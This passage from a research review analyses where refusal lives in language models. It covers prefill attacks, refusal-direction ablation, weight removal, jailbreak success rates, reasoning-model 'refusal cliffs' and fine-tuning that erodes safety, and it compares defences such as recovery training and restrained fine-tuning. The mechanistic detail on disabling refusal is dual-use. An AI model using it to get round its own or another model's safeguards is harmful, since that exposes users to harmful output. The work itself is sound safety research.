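In Gemma-2-9B, ordinary fine-tuning and preference training both spread refusal fairly evenly over the components measured. Local edits then worked poorly. Steering one attention head barely helped the fine-tuned version and made the preference-trained version refuse more harmless requests. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering the activations towards refusal severely damaged general ability. The three versions scored between 28.5% and 35.5% on a sample of MMLU questions, and between 0% and 4% under the stronger of two steering strengths.

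Spreading refusal across components conflicts with correcting it locally, partly by definition, because if no single component matters much, changing one can't do much either. The conflict may be milder for directions than for attention heads, since Coalson and Hong could still induce refusal in their fail-closed models by adding one direction. The conflict remains for reducing refusal, because a model that allowed this with a small edit would also be easy to attack.

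The same experiments show that spreading refusal widely across a model's components doesn't make the model robust. The two versions of Gemma-2-9B with evenly spread refusal were tested on 2,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests. The version with ordinary fine-tuning gave harmful answers to 44.2% of them, and the version with preference training to 3.4%. They refused similar shares of XSTest's harmless requests, 36.0% and 31.6%. Something other than the even spread of refusal must have protected the second model.

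The preference-trained models had different training data, which could explain part of the gap. Nguyen and colleagues also excluded methods in which a model learns from its own new responses, and tested only models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The three-way trade-off they observed in these models may not hold for others.

### Keeping the decision early

*ShallowDefend* lets a short early part of the response keep determining the rest, but changes what that part contains. The model first writes a brief assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards it for the right decision. The training conversations are built from requests already known to be harmful or harmless, so a simple rule can check the decision without a judge model.

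The tests used attacks that spread a harmful request over several innocent-looking messages. With the rule-based reward, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% in Qwen3-8B. With ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, it reached 75.9% in Llama and 59.9% in Qwen. The rule-based reward also made both models refuse more harmless requests. On XSTest, these refusals rose from 10.0% to 20.4% in Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% in Qwen. On a second test of harmless requests, both models refused more than half.

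Most of the protection came from the written decision. Leaving out the assessment reduced safety fairly little, but leaving out the decision made the model less safe on every test, and worse than the original model against attacks written by people.

The safety of the response still depends heavily on one point, the model's decision whether to comply. When the experimenters overwrote that decision, replies could become either safer or less safe. Training made replies safer than the overwritten decision alone would suggest, so the model had gained some ability to recover. But anyone who can prefill a response could fill in "comply". The design protects well against users who can only send messages, but less well against someone who controls the model's output.

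### Which repairs carry over

The table below shows how each repair performed against each kind of attack. Percentages are attack success rates after training, except where the table gives refusal rates. "Not tested" marks combinations that none of these studies measured. The table omits the study by Nguyen and colleagues because they compared training methods without testing a repair in this way.

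Half of the table's gaps are in its last column. Removing safety-critical weights from a recovery-trained model would be an especially useful test, because Wei and colleagues were able to locate such weights using only the part of a response that states the refusal. If those weights matter mainly for starting a refusal at the beginning of a response, a model that can also start refusing later might depend on a different or larger set.

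| Weakness trained against | Prefill | Ablating a direction | Removing weights or neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tokens: recovery training | 0.2–3.0% (Xie and colleagues) | 77–81% in three models (Xie and colleagues); 1–2% in three models and 42.5% in a fourth (Coalson and Hong) | Not tested |
| First tokens: written decision (*ShallowDefend*) | Overwriting the decision still changes the reply | Not tested | Not tested |
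| One direction: extended refusals (Abu Shairah and colleagues) | Not tested | Refusal stays at 91–97% | Not tested |
| One direction: random ablation without harmful openings (Xie and colleagues) | 83.7% | 0.0% | Not tested |
| One direction: fail-closed training (Coalson and Hong) | At most 5.5% in three models, 83.5–87.5% in Llama-3-8B | 0–1.5% for the difference in means, up to 17% for an optimised direction | Disabling refusal costs much more general ability |
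| Few neurons: NeuronGuard (Gao and colleagues) | Not tested | Not tested | 2–4% |

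## Cases where the forms of concentration come apart

Some experiments on models that have not been retrained also show one form of concentration without another. Several depend on the difference between detecting that a request is harmful and refusing it.

### Detecting harm without refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the prompt omits the template tokens that normally follow the user's words. The request is complete without these tokens, so refusal seems to form at them, at least in some cases.

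Zhao and colleagues therefore compared activations at the last token of the request with activations at the last token of the template, in Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2 models. Ordinary examples can't separate harm from refusal, because models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. So they took the models' mistakes, which were harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones that it had refused, and checked whether their activations were more like those of refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones.

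When the model answered a harmful request, its internal state at the end of the request still resembled its state for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, at the end of the template, it resembled the state for requests that models answer. When the model refused a harmless request, its state first resembled the state for other harmless requests, then the state for requests that models refuse.

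Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have changed its estimate of the harm by the end of the template. To test this, they extracted a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. They then appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

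The two directions clearly do different things. But "No" is also a natural way to refuse, so a push towards refusal could produce that word and hide a change in the model's estimate of harm. According to a reply in the comments on the forum version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a model pushed along the refusal direction may also decline instead of answering if the question doesn't demand one of the two words. The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because "Certainly" is the opposite of how a refusal usually opens.

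Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. This suggests that many ways of detecting harm lead to one way of refusing. That would explain why Wei and colleagues could detect harm from nearly every attention head while a small edit disabled refusal. It would also explain why the safety regions that Li and colleagues identified changed with the category of harm, even though one direction controls most refusals.

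The jailbreaks mentioned earlier that suppress refusal but not the harm signal seem to act at the narrow stage where the model turns that signal into a refusal. A classifier that Zhao and colleagues built on Qwen2's own harmfulness signal was right on 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. *HARC* (2026) instead fine-tunes a model to link the harmfulness and refusal directions, in both the prompt and the response.

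### Reviving refusal in the middle of a response

The same gap appears once a model has started to comply. As described earlier, inserting the tokens that open the assistant's turn makes signs of harm easier to read from the model's activations. *Any-Depth Alignment* shows that inserting this header also changes the model's behavior.

The experimenters fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, then prefilled other models with the beginnings of its harmful answers, which averaged over 3,500 tokens. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. When they inserted the header after the harmful text, the model refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

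Recovery training was much less effective after 500 harmful tokens. At that point, the original Gemma-2-9B refused between 0% and 1.3% of requests, depending on the dataset, and a recovery-trained version refused 47% to 61%.

Refusal returns when a header is inserted after 500 tokens, far from the start of the response. The first few tokens are therefore special partly because they follow a header, not only because they come early. This suggests a link between the first-token finding and the refusal direction, since Arditi and colleagues' best direction usually came from the last template token before the response, and inserting a header recreates that position. An easy test would be to insert the header into a model whose refusal direction has been ablated. If refusal still returned, the header would have to restore it through another mechanism.

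Another, more ordinary explanation is that the header ends the harmful answer and opens a new turn, so the model may be responding to a harmful conversation, which is easier than breaking off its own sentence. Under either explanation, the model can still detect the harm after hundreds of tokens of compliance.

Detecting harmful text isn't always enough to restore refusal. In a small DeepSeek reasoning model, inserting the header was less effective at restoring refusals, but a simple classifier using the header's activations still detected nearly all the harmful text.

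### A strong harm signal that a prefill overrides

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) provides the strongest case for separation. Kwon prefilled the responses of four models, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, with "Sure, here is". Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on 100 harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. In a check of 50 longer outputs, 48 weren't refusals and 45 of those contained harmful content, so the model was complying with the requests.

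Kwon also trained a classifier to detect harm from the activations at the last token of the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 1, its scores averaged 0.975 for the requests that the model answered after the prefill, 0.966 for requests that the model refused without a prefill, and 0.055 for harmless requests.

The prefill could not have changed these scores because, as Kwon points out, a transformer processes text from left to right, so nothing after the prompt can alter the activations at the prompt. The informative result is that the model complied even though the signal was strong before the prefill.

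The signal did matter when the prefill was weaker. After the opening "I understand you're asking", the model refused 41 of 70 harmful requests and answered the other 29. In random pairs of one refused and one answered request, the refused request had the higher harm score 63% to 72% of the time, depending on the layer, compared with 50% expected by chance.

Kwon next tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction back during the response. The test covered the prefill and 18 generated tokens, for a total of 22 positions.

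| Where Kwon added the harm direction | Refusal after the prefill |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3% |
| Onset of the response only | 9% |
| First half | 42% |
| Whole response | 41% |
| Second half, at double strength | 6% |
| Whole response, at half strength | 0% |

Adding the direction at only the first half of the response was as effective as adding it throughout, while adding it at only the second half had almost no effect. In a follow-up test, the first third was enough. But adding the direction only at the generated tokens, and not at the prefill ("Sure, here is"), restored at most 3% of refusals. So the addition works mainly by changing how the model processes the prefill, and the early generated tokens then strengthen the effect.

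The contrast is less dramatic because a push in the second half leaves only about eleven tokens in which a refusal could appear, and because some of the restoration isn't specific to harm. Random directions of the same size restored 13% to 14% on average. The harm direction restored more than random directions even when Kwon computed it from one set of requests and tested it on another (42% against 13%).

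### Ordinary continuation

To find out how the prefill keeps affecting the response, Kwon cut the attention from the first nine generated tokens to the prefilled words. Refusal rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of responses with harmful content fell from 51% to 18%. Cutting the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt, or cutting attention to the prefill later in the response, had almost no effect.

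This could be because the prefill suppresses a refusal mechanism that safety training built, and cutting the attention lets that mechanism work again. Or the model might just be continuing the text in front of it, as any language model does.

Testing a base model can help decide between them, because it has no safety training for the prefill to suppress. When Kwon made the same cut in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but it stayed at 64% with the control cut. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, harmful content fell from 68% to 30% with the same cut and to 66% with the control.

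Much of the prefill's influence therefore seems to come from pretraining. This agrees with the argument in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that models continue in the direction a text has already taken. Safety training affects what happens when that influence weakens. In the aligned model, 24% of the probability that the cut took away from the compliant continuation went to refusal words, compared with only 3% in the base model.

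If prefilling works mainly through ordinary continuation, it exploits an ability that every language model needs to write coherently, not a flaw in the refusal direction or the safety-critical weights. That would explain why Llama-3-8B stayed vulnerable to prefills when two groups protected its refusal direction.

The control shows that ordinary continuation is enough to produce this kind of dependence, but it doesn't rule out some active suppression in the aligned model as well. The attention cut can't affect the first generated token, because the model predicts that token from the last prefilled word. So the experiment tests how compliance continues and gives little evidence about how it starts. Even with the cut, 76% of the aligned model's responses weren't refusals.

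### Whether Kwon's results contradict the single direction

Kwon found no part of Qwen2.5-1.5B that refusal depends on. Removing any one of its 336 attention heads left refusal at 100%, and so did removing all the attention in a middle layer. Removing the attention in the first layer ended refusal, but only because it reduced the output to gibberish. Kwon also concludes that no single direction carries the decision to refuse.

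The result for heads fits well with a single refusal direction. Reblitz-Richardson found that dozens of heads contribute to the refusal decision in OLMo-3, so removing one head should hardly matter. Kwon did not test MLP neurons, and Kazemi and colleagues found single MLP neurons that control refusal.

The conclusion about directions is much weaker, mainly because Kwon only read or added directions, while Arditi and colleagues' claim rests largely on ablating them. Wang and colleagues ablated directions in Qwen2.5-3B, one of Kwon's four models, and found that ablating one worked nearly as well as ablating five.

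Kwon's main evidence that the decision is spread over many directions comes from the 70 requests with the weaker prefill. The best difference in means separated refused from answered requests with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A logistic regression on the same activations reached 0.85, which Kwon takes as a sign that the decision has several dimensions. But a logistic regression with two outcomes computes

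w · x + b,

so it also reads the activations along a single direction, w. The gap shows that the difference in means was not the best direction for this purpose. It doesn't show that the decision needs more than one. Kwon also found that the classifier improved as it used more of the main axes along which the activations vary, but a single direction that lies at an angle to many of those axes would give the same result.

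This also changes how to interpret Kwon's counterexample. In SmolLM2-1.7B, the difference in means did slightly better than the regression (0.83 against 0.81), and Kwon concludes that this model's decision, unlike Qwen's, is essentially a single direction. A simpler reading is that the two methods happened to find equally good directions in SmolLM2. That test used only 50 requests, and SmolLM2 refuses just 63% of harmful requests even without a prefill.

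One of Kwon's own experiments is good evidence for a single direction. Kwon averaged the model's activations early in its normal refusals, subtracted its average activations in the same part of its responses after a prefill, and added the difference during prefilled responses. On new requests, refusal rose from about 0% to 74%, while random vectors of the same size had no effect. In Phi-3-mini, refusal rose from 1% to 69%. The difference between two averages is one vector, like Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, although Kwon describes the experiment as transferring the model's full refusal state.

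The two sets of results therefore don't conflict. Refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B depends heavily on the first tokens but not on any single attention head, and the experiments don't rule out control by one direction. Kwon is the sole author and worked mostly with small models, but is unusually open about results that failed their controls. The prefill was less effective in the larger models tested, with 24% of refusals surviving in Qwen2.5-7B and 15% in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium.

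### First tokens when the model reasons before answering

Whether an ordinary chat model refuses or complies is settled by the time it writes the first words the user sees. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning first, so the outcome could be settled at any point along the way. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on text written by its large reasoning model R1. Researchers studying two of these, R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, have placed that point at the first token of the reasoning, in its first sentence and at its end.

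*First Token Matters* locates the weakness at the first token. The study measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along refusal directions taken from a related chat model. On this measure, the R1 models stayed fairly close to the chat models while processing a harmful prompt, then dropped sharply as they began to reason.

The drop alone isn't strong evidence. The experimenters chose the attention heads behind these directions for their effect on the choice between "I" and "Sure". R1 models nearly always begin with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they go on to refuse, so a low score at that point may just reflect the word the model is about to write. R1-Distill-Llama-8B also showed a drop on harmless prompts.

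Changing the first token is a better test. When the experimenters made the reasoning begin with the word "Safety", the attack success rate fell from 37.4% to 4.5% in the Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in the Qwen model. Longer prefixes, of up to eight tokens, were not consistently better. The experimenters also trained an artificial token to make the model safer. Placing it at the start of the reasoning reduced the Llama model's attack success rate to 2.2%, but a token trained the same way for the start of the user's prompt left the rate at 41.9%.

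In the R1 models, the first token still has a large influence on the outcome, but it no longer shows whether the model will refuse. An opening "Okay" can lead to refusal or compliance, while in ordinary chat models an opening "I" is nearly enough to identify a refusal.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, looked for the decision to refuse or comply in the text of the model's reasoning. They had each model reason about a prompt five separate times and write five responses from each piece of reasoning. They then scored every response from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In both R1 models, the average standard deviation of the scores was about half as large among responses from the same reasoning as among all responses to a prompt.

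Part of that reduction could occur even if the reasoning had no influence. Suppose that one of a prompt's 25 responses complies and 24 refuse. The standard deviation over all 25 is 0.20. Four of the five groups have no variation and the fifth has a standard deviation of 0.40, so the average standard deviation within groups is only 0.08.

Results for individual prompts are more convincing. For a request about identity theft, Yamaguchi and colleagues generated ten responses from each of five reasoning traces by the R1 Llama model. All ten responses complied fully for two of the traces and refused for the other three.

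The first sentence of the reasoning often determined whether the model complied. The average compliance score was 0.98 when the reasoning began by wondering how someone might commit identity theft, and 0.00 when it began by noting that someone was asking how to do so. The same sentences scored 1.00 and 0.13 in the R1 Qwen model. Whether the reasoning adopts the question or observes it doesn't fully explain the scores, because another opening that adopted the question scored only 0.18 in the Llama model. Yamaguchi and colleagues picked prompts whose outcome depended on the reasoning, so first sentences probably matter less on most requests.

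In the third study, *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found the failure at the opposite end. They trained a classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it to every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, including the R1 models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, levelled off and then fell sharply over the last few tokens, where a fixed template closes the reasoning. They call this drop the *refusal cliff*. Better-aligned models such as Qwen3-Thinking had little or no cliff.

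Yin and colleagues point out that the same closing template causes no such drop on harmless prompts. That isn't a strong control, because the score on a harmless prompt is presumably already too low to fall much. In a more useful test, they stopped the reasoning early and made the model answer. The cliff became smaller and the model refused more often.

The three accounts can all be true of the same model. The refusal signal could drop when reasoning starts, recover as the model considers the request, and drop again when it turns to the answer. A dip lasting one token would be easy to miss in Yin and colleagues' curves, which plot reasoning of any length on a scale from 0 to 100. Both drops, like the header in the middle of a response, occur where one part of the conversation format gives way to another. Refusal in these models may depend less on the first few tokens of a response than on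 such transitions. One test would be to start the reasoning with "Safety" and see whether the drop at the end also disappears.

### Ablation in reasoning models

Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed refusal directions from each model's activations on prompts it consistently refused and prompts it consistently answered. They took one direction from the end of the prompt and another from the reasoning. The table shows the share of 487 harmful and borderline prompts that each model refused, followed by average compliance scores on 24 prompts that all the models normally refuse.

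| Model | Refusal, no ablation | Refusal, reasoning direction ablated | Refusal, prompt direction ablated | Compliance on the 24 prompts, reasoning direction | Compliance on the 24 prompts, prompt direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 0.4% | 10.1% | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 7.5% | 8.5% | 0.50 | 0.60 |

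One direction still removed most refusals in the larger set. Ablation reduced refusal in GPT-OSS-20B from 93.4% to 3.5%, so the search method may explain the earlier failure to find an effective direction in that model. Results were much less consistent on the 24 prompts that the models refuse most firmly. In the R1 Llama model, the reasoning direction was far more effective than the prompt direction, and the two directions generally had low cosine similarity in all the models. A single direction can be enough, but in some models it matters whether researchers look for it in the prompt or in the reasoning.

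Ablation also damaged reasoning models more than ordinary chat models. Their scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5% to 30% of the original value, whereas Llama-3-70B lost less than half a point on two easier tests. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

That may be right, but Yamaguchi and colleagues' selection method could explain some of the damage. They chose the layer where ablation produced the most compliance while the text stayed coherent and complete, a looser requirement than Arditi and colleagues' check on harmless instructions. Small errors can also build up over thousands of tokens of reasoning, so the harder tests may reveal damage that a short multiple-choice answer would not.

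### Attention heads that work against refusal

Yin and colleagues traced the refusal cliff to a small set of attention heads. They applied their refusal classifier separately to each head's output at the end of the reasoning to measure its effect on the predicted chance of refusal. Most heads had little effect, but a few, mainly in the later layers, strongly lowered that chance. Removing 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate below 10%. The unmodified R1 models had answered about 32% of harmful requests on one benchmark.

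A model that stops writing sensible text also scores well on this measure. Yin and colleagues removed no more than 3% of heads when testing full responses because removing more could make the text incoherent, so some of the improvement might come from a milder loss of coherence. Their fine-tuning results are better evidence that the models only needed help to act on what they had detected. Training on the 700 examples with the largest cliffs reduced the attack success rate to 5.0% in the Llama model and 3.0% in the Qwen model, compared with 2.5% and 1.0% after training on the full set of about 40,000.

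These heads are concentrated in a different sense from Wei and colleagues' safety-critical region. Removing the heads makes a model refuse, instead of making it comply as removing that region does. Finding a sparse set of heads that suppresses refusal is not evidence that refusal itself depends on a sparse set of weights, and a reasoning model could easily have one without the other.

The suppressing heads might still be connected to the refusal direction. If they suppress refusal by writing against it, removing them should no longer bring refusals back once that direction is ablated. If refusals did come back, the heads would have to be suppressing them in some other way.

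## What fine-tuning on harmless data shows

Fine-tuning can also weaken refusal unintentionally. Companies and researchers often fine-tune an aligned model on their own data, for example to make it better at summarising conversations or solving mathematics problems. Even if the data contain no harmful requests, the model may afterwards answer requests it used to refuse.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with answers. The attack success rate on the HEx-PHI benchmark rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and in Qwen2.5-7B it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

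The same training damaged general ability. Llama's score on the knowledge test MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing. Qwen lost less than a tenth of its advantage, so its results are better evidence that refusal is unusually fragile.

Qi and colleagues found smaller effects. When they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Samsum, a set of conversation summaries, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K raised it only to 3.3%. Gemma-7B's rate stayed below 3% on all three harmless datasets they tried. Fine-tuning on harmless data therefore doesn't always weaken safety much, and the damage depends on the model, the data and how strongly the training changes the weights.

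### What each account predicts

If training on harmless data weakens refusal by changing the model's predictions for the first few tokens, keeping those predictions close to the original ones should preserve refusal. If it does so by disturbing the refusal direction, holding activations steady along that direction should be enough. If it does so by overwriting safety-critical weights, freezing those weights should be enough.

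If restraining part of a model during fine-tuning preserves refusal, that is only weak evidence for the explanation that motivated the restraint, because almost anything that slows training will preserve some refusal. Comparing the result with that of an equally strong restraint on another part of the model helps. A restraint that fails is also hard to interpret, since training may have weakened refusal through changes the restraint didn't block.

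### Restraining the early tokens

The best-known figures on how fast refusal disappears come from fine-tuning on harmful examples, not harmless ones. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

The loss and the size of the gradient were both much higher at the first few tokens of the harmful answers than at later ones. An aligned model assigns a low probability to the opening of a harmful answer, but once the opening is there, it already assigns a fairly high probability to the rest. As training went on, the model's predictions changed most from the original ones at the first few tokens.

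Qi and colleagues found large gradients at the first tokens with harmless data too, but for a different reason. Alignment had trained the model to open its answers to ordinary requests with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The summaries in Samsum and the database queries in SQL Create Context, another of their datasets, have no such opening. Fine-tuning therefore had to remove an opening to which the model gave very high probability. Qi and colleagues suggest that these large updates also disrupt the openings of refusals.

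The timing fits this explanation. After ten steps, the attack success rate had reached 13.6% with the database queries and 22.1% with the summaries. After more than 600 steps, it was only 14.9% and 25.5%. But the timing would also fit any other explanation in which large early updates weaken refusal. A more direct test would be to add the model's usual opening to every training answer and check whether the model still refuses harmful requests.

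To restrain the early tokens, Qi and colleagues replaced the usual training loss with

−Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log [p(yₜ) / p₀(yₜ)]),

where p(yₜ) is the probability that the model now gives to token t of the training answer, p₀(yₜ) is the probability that the original aligned model gave it, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The effect is easier to see in the gradient. At each token it equals the ordinary gradient multiplied by

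2 / (1 + k^βₜ), with k = p(yₜ)/p₀(yₜ).

At the start, k and the multiplier are both 1, so training proceeds as usual. Once a token is ten times as likely as it was at the start, the multiplier is 0.89 if β is 0.1 but only 0.02 if β is 2. A large β therefore nearly stops training at that token after a moderate change. Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

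The restraint has no effect at the very start, so they combined it with a *warm-up*, in which the learning rate rises gradually over the first ten steps. They also tested the restraint and the warm-up separately. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary training | Warm-up only | Restraint only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 89.4% | 29.1% | 4.6% |
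| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.8% | 23.1% | 3.2% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 2.0% |

With harmful data, both the restraint and its position matter. A weak restraint on every token (β of 0.1) left the attack success rate at 86.2%, while a strong one (β of 2) reduced it to 0.5%. But the strong restraint also made the model learn less from harmless data. The model still learned the database task fairly well, but its accuracy on school mathematics fell to 2.1%, compared with 41.7% after ordinary training. Restraining mainly the first five tokens kept most of the benefit of fine-tuning, with 37.4% accuracy on mathematics.

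With harmless data, the evidence for the early-token account is much weaker than the last column suggests. Warm-up alone, which slows training equally at every token, gave nearly all the protection. The restraint without warm-up gave no protection on the conversation summaries. Qi and colleagues attribute most of the safety improvement to their objective, but this is right only for the harmful data.

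Their recovery-trained model gives better evidence. It had learned to refuse even after beginning a harmful answer, and it went through ordinary fine-tuning without the restraint or the warm-up. Its attack success rate was 2.1% after training on the summaries and 3.8% after training on the database queries, compared with 23.4% and 15.4% for the original model. Greater depth therefore seems to protect refusal against harmless training. It protected much less against training on harmful answers, which still raised the rate to 55.2%.

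The recovery-trained model had also received extra safety training, which might have helped regardless of its content. But extra safety training doesn't reliably protect a model. Guo and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 additional safety examples, which brought the attack success rate to 0%. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised the rate to 85.7%, higher than in the model without the additional safety training.

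*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) constrains particular tokens instead of positions. It keeps the model's confidence in a small set of safety-related tokens close to the original model's at every step of the response, and leaves other tokens mostly free. This would also cover a refusal that starts late in the response.

### Freezing the critical weights

Wei and colleagues tested whether freezing safety-critical weights would preserve a model's refusals during fine-tuning. They froze the weight entries most important for refusals in Llama-2-7B-Chat and fine-tuned the rest on 10, 50 or 100 Alpaca examples. The table shows attack success rates on plain harmful requests.

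| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 19% | 40% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

With 100 examples, freezing nearly half the model did not change the rate, and freezing two thirds of it reduced the rate by only five percentage points. Freezing did reduce the rate with 10 examples, but the largest reduction came from freezing far more than the 3% of entries whose removal disables refusal. When that much is frozen, the benefit may come simply from having less of the model that can change.

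Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original refusal mechanism. This is compatible with their finding that refusal depends on a few weights. Suppose a model compares two scores. The refusal score is a·h, where a is a weight and h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. The compliance score is c. If a is 3 and c is 1, the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Deleting a makes the model answer everything, so refusal depends on a. But the model also answers everything if a stays frozen at 3 and training raises c to 4. Harmless fine-tuning could easily do this, because every example rewards answering and none rewards refusing.

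Guo and colleagues observed something similar inside Llama-3.1-8B. Just before the first token of the response, they converted the residual stream after each layer into token scores and compared the highest-scoring refusal token with the highest-scoring compliance token. In the aligned model, the refusal score overtook the compliance score in the late layers. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher.

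Guo and colleagues also copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, one layer at a time. Copying the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the aligned model's preference for refusal, and they conclude that computation in that layer is the main cause of the change. But only the conversion to token scores comes after the last layer, so copying its output would restore nearly all the preference whichever layers had caused the change. The comparison of token scores is more informative, though it doesn't identify which weights were responsible.

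Refusal is easy to restore after this kind of fine-tuning. Ten safety examples reduced the attack success rate to 0%, and 50 did the same after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples. Guo and colleagues tested the repaired model's general ability, but those tests would not show whether it had also started refusing harmless requests. Opening the response with "I'm sorry" also reduced the attack success rate, from 59.6% to 2.1% in one version of Llama and from 85.7% to 34.9% in another. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's knowledge of harm survives fine-tuning, but the evidence is weak because refusal openings also work on base models that never had safety training.

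Freezing larger units might work better than freezing scattered entries. Li and colleagues point to two studies in which freezing safety-critical layers or neurons preserved refusal. However, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tested layer freezing with more demanding data, a mix of reasoning problems and general dialogue. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, freezing layers reduced the average attack success rate only from 61.2% to 47.4%, and accuracy on the reasoning problems fell from 66.0% to 59.6%. When the data also contained 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was higher with frozen layers (76.2%) than with none frozen (67.1%).

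SWAT, another weight-based method, did better in the same test. It puts more of the early learning into parts of the model that can change without much loss of safety. This reduced the average rate to 27.8% with no loss of accuracy. So it matters which weights training changes, even though locking the apparently critical ones gives little protection.

### Looking for a safety subspace

Fine-tuning might also damage refusal through certain combinations of weight changes. If so, developers could remove those combinations from each update. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such combinations in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from the aligned model's and took the strongest directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They built a second candidate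 from base models they trained only on safe responses.

They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics or on harmful answers. The subspace contained about the same share of the mathematical update as of the harmful one, whereas a subspace specific to safety should contain more of the harmful one. Keeping only the part of an update inside the subspace preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large part in a random subspace, whether the effect was better mathematics or more harmful answers. Any training seems to be effective along the subspace's directions.

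Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the subspace. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together. The main directions of the harmful update overlapped more with those of the mathematics update than with those of the alignment update.

These results are a serious problem for defences that filter updates through a fixed subspace, but they don't contradict Wei and colleagues. Alignment also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so the difference between aligned and base weights reflects more than safety. Wei and colleagues looked for safety ranks only after excluding directions important for general tasks. Ponkshe and colleagues measured harmfulness only after training that included harmful examples, so their study is only indirectly relevant to harmless data.

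They found no separate safety subspace in the activations, where the main directions for harmful and useful prompts overlapped heavily. A refusal direction could still exist, because two sets of activations can share most of their main directions and still differ along one that controls refusal.

### Why harmless updates might drift into sensitive directions

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that even if refusal depends on only a few directions among billions of weights, harmless training moves the weights along those directions because its path curves. A random update would have little effect on them. With d sensitive directions and n weights, on average only d/n of the update's squared length lies along the sensitive ones.

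Take an invented model with two weights, x and y, both starting at 0. Refusal depends only on y, and the fine-tuning loss is −x − cxy. Training changes x at the rate 1 + cy and y at the rate cx. At the start, y isn't changing at all, so the training looks safe. But x grows roughly as t, the training time, which makes y grow as ct²/2. If the damage to refusal is λy²/2, it grows as

λc²t⁴/8.

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

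Springer and colleagues prove that damage grows at least this fast early in training if three conditions hold: refusal is sensitive to weight changes in only a few directions, the first update nearly avoids those directions, and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the training path towards them. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how much small weight changes alter the model's predictions. For a small update Δ, the loss of alignment is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ.

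They call the resulting damage inevitable, but that is true only under those conditions. They confirmed that in real models sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but measuring the third condition would take too much computation.

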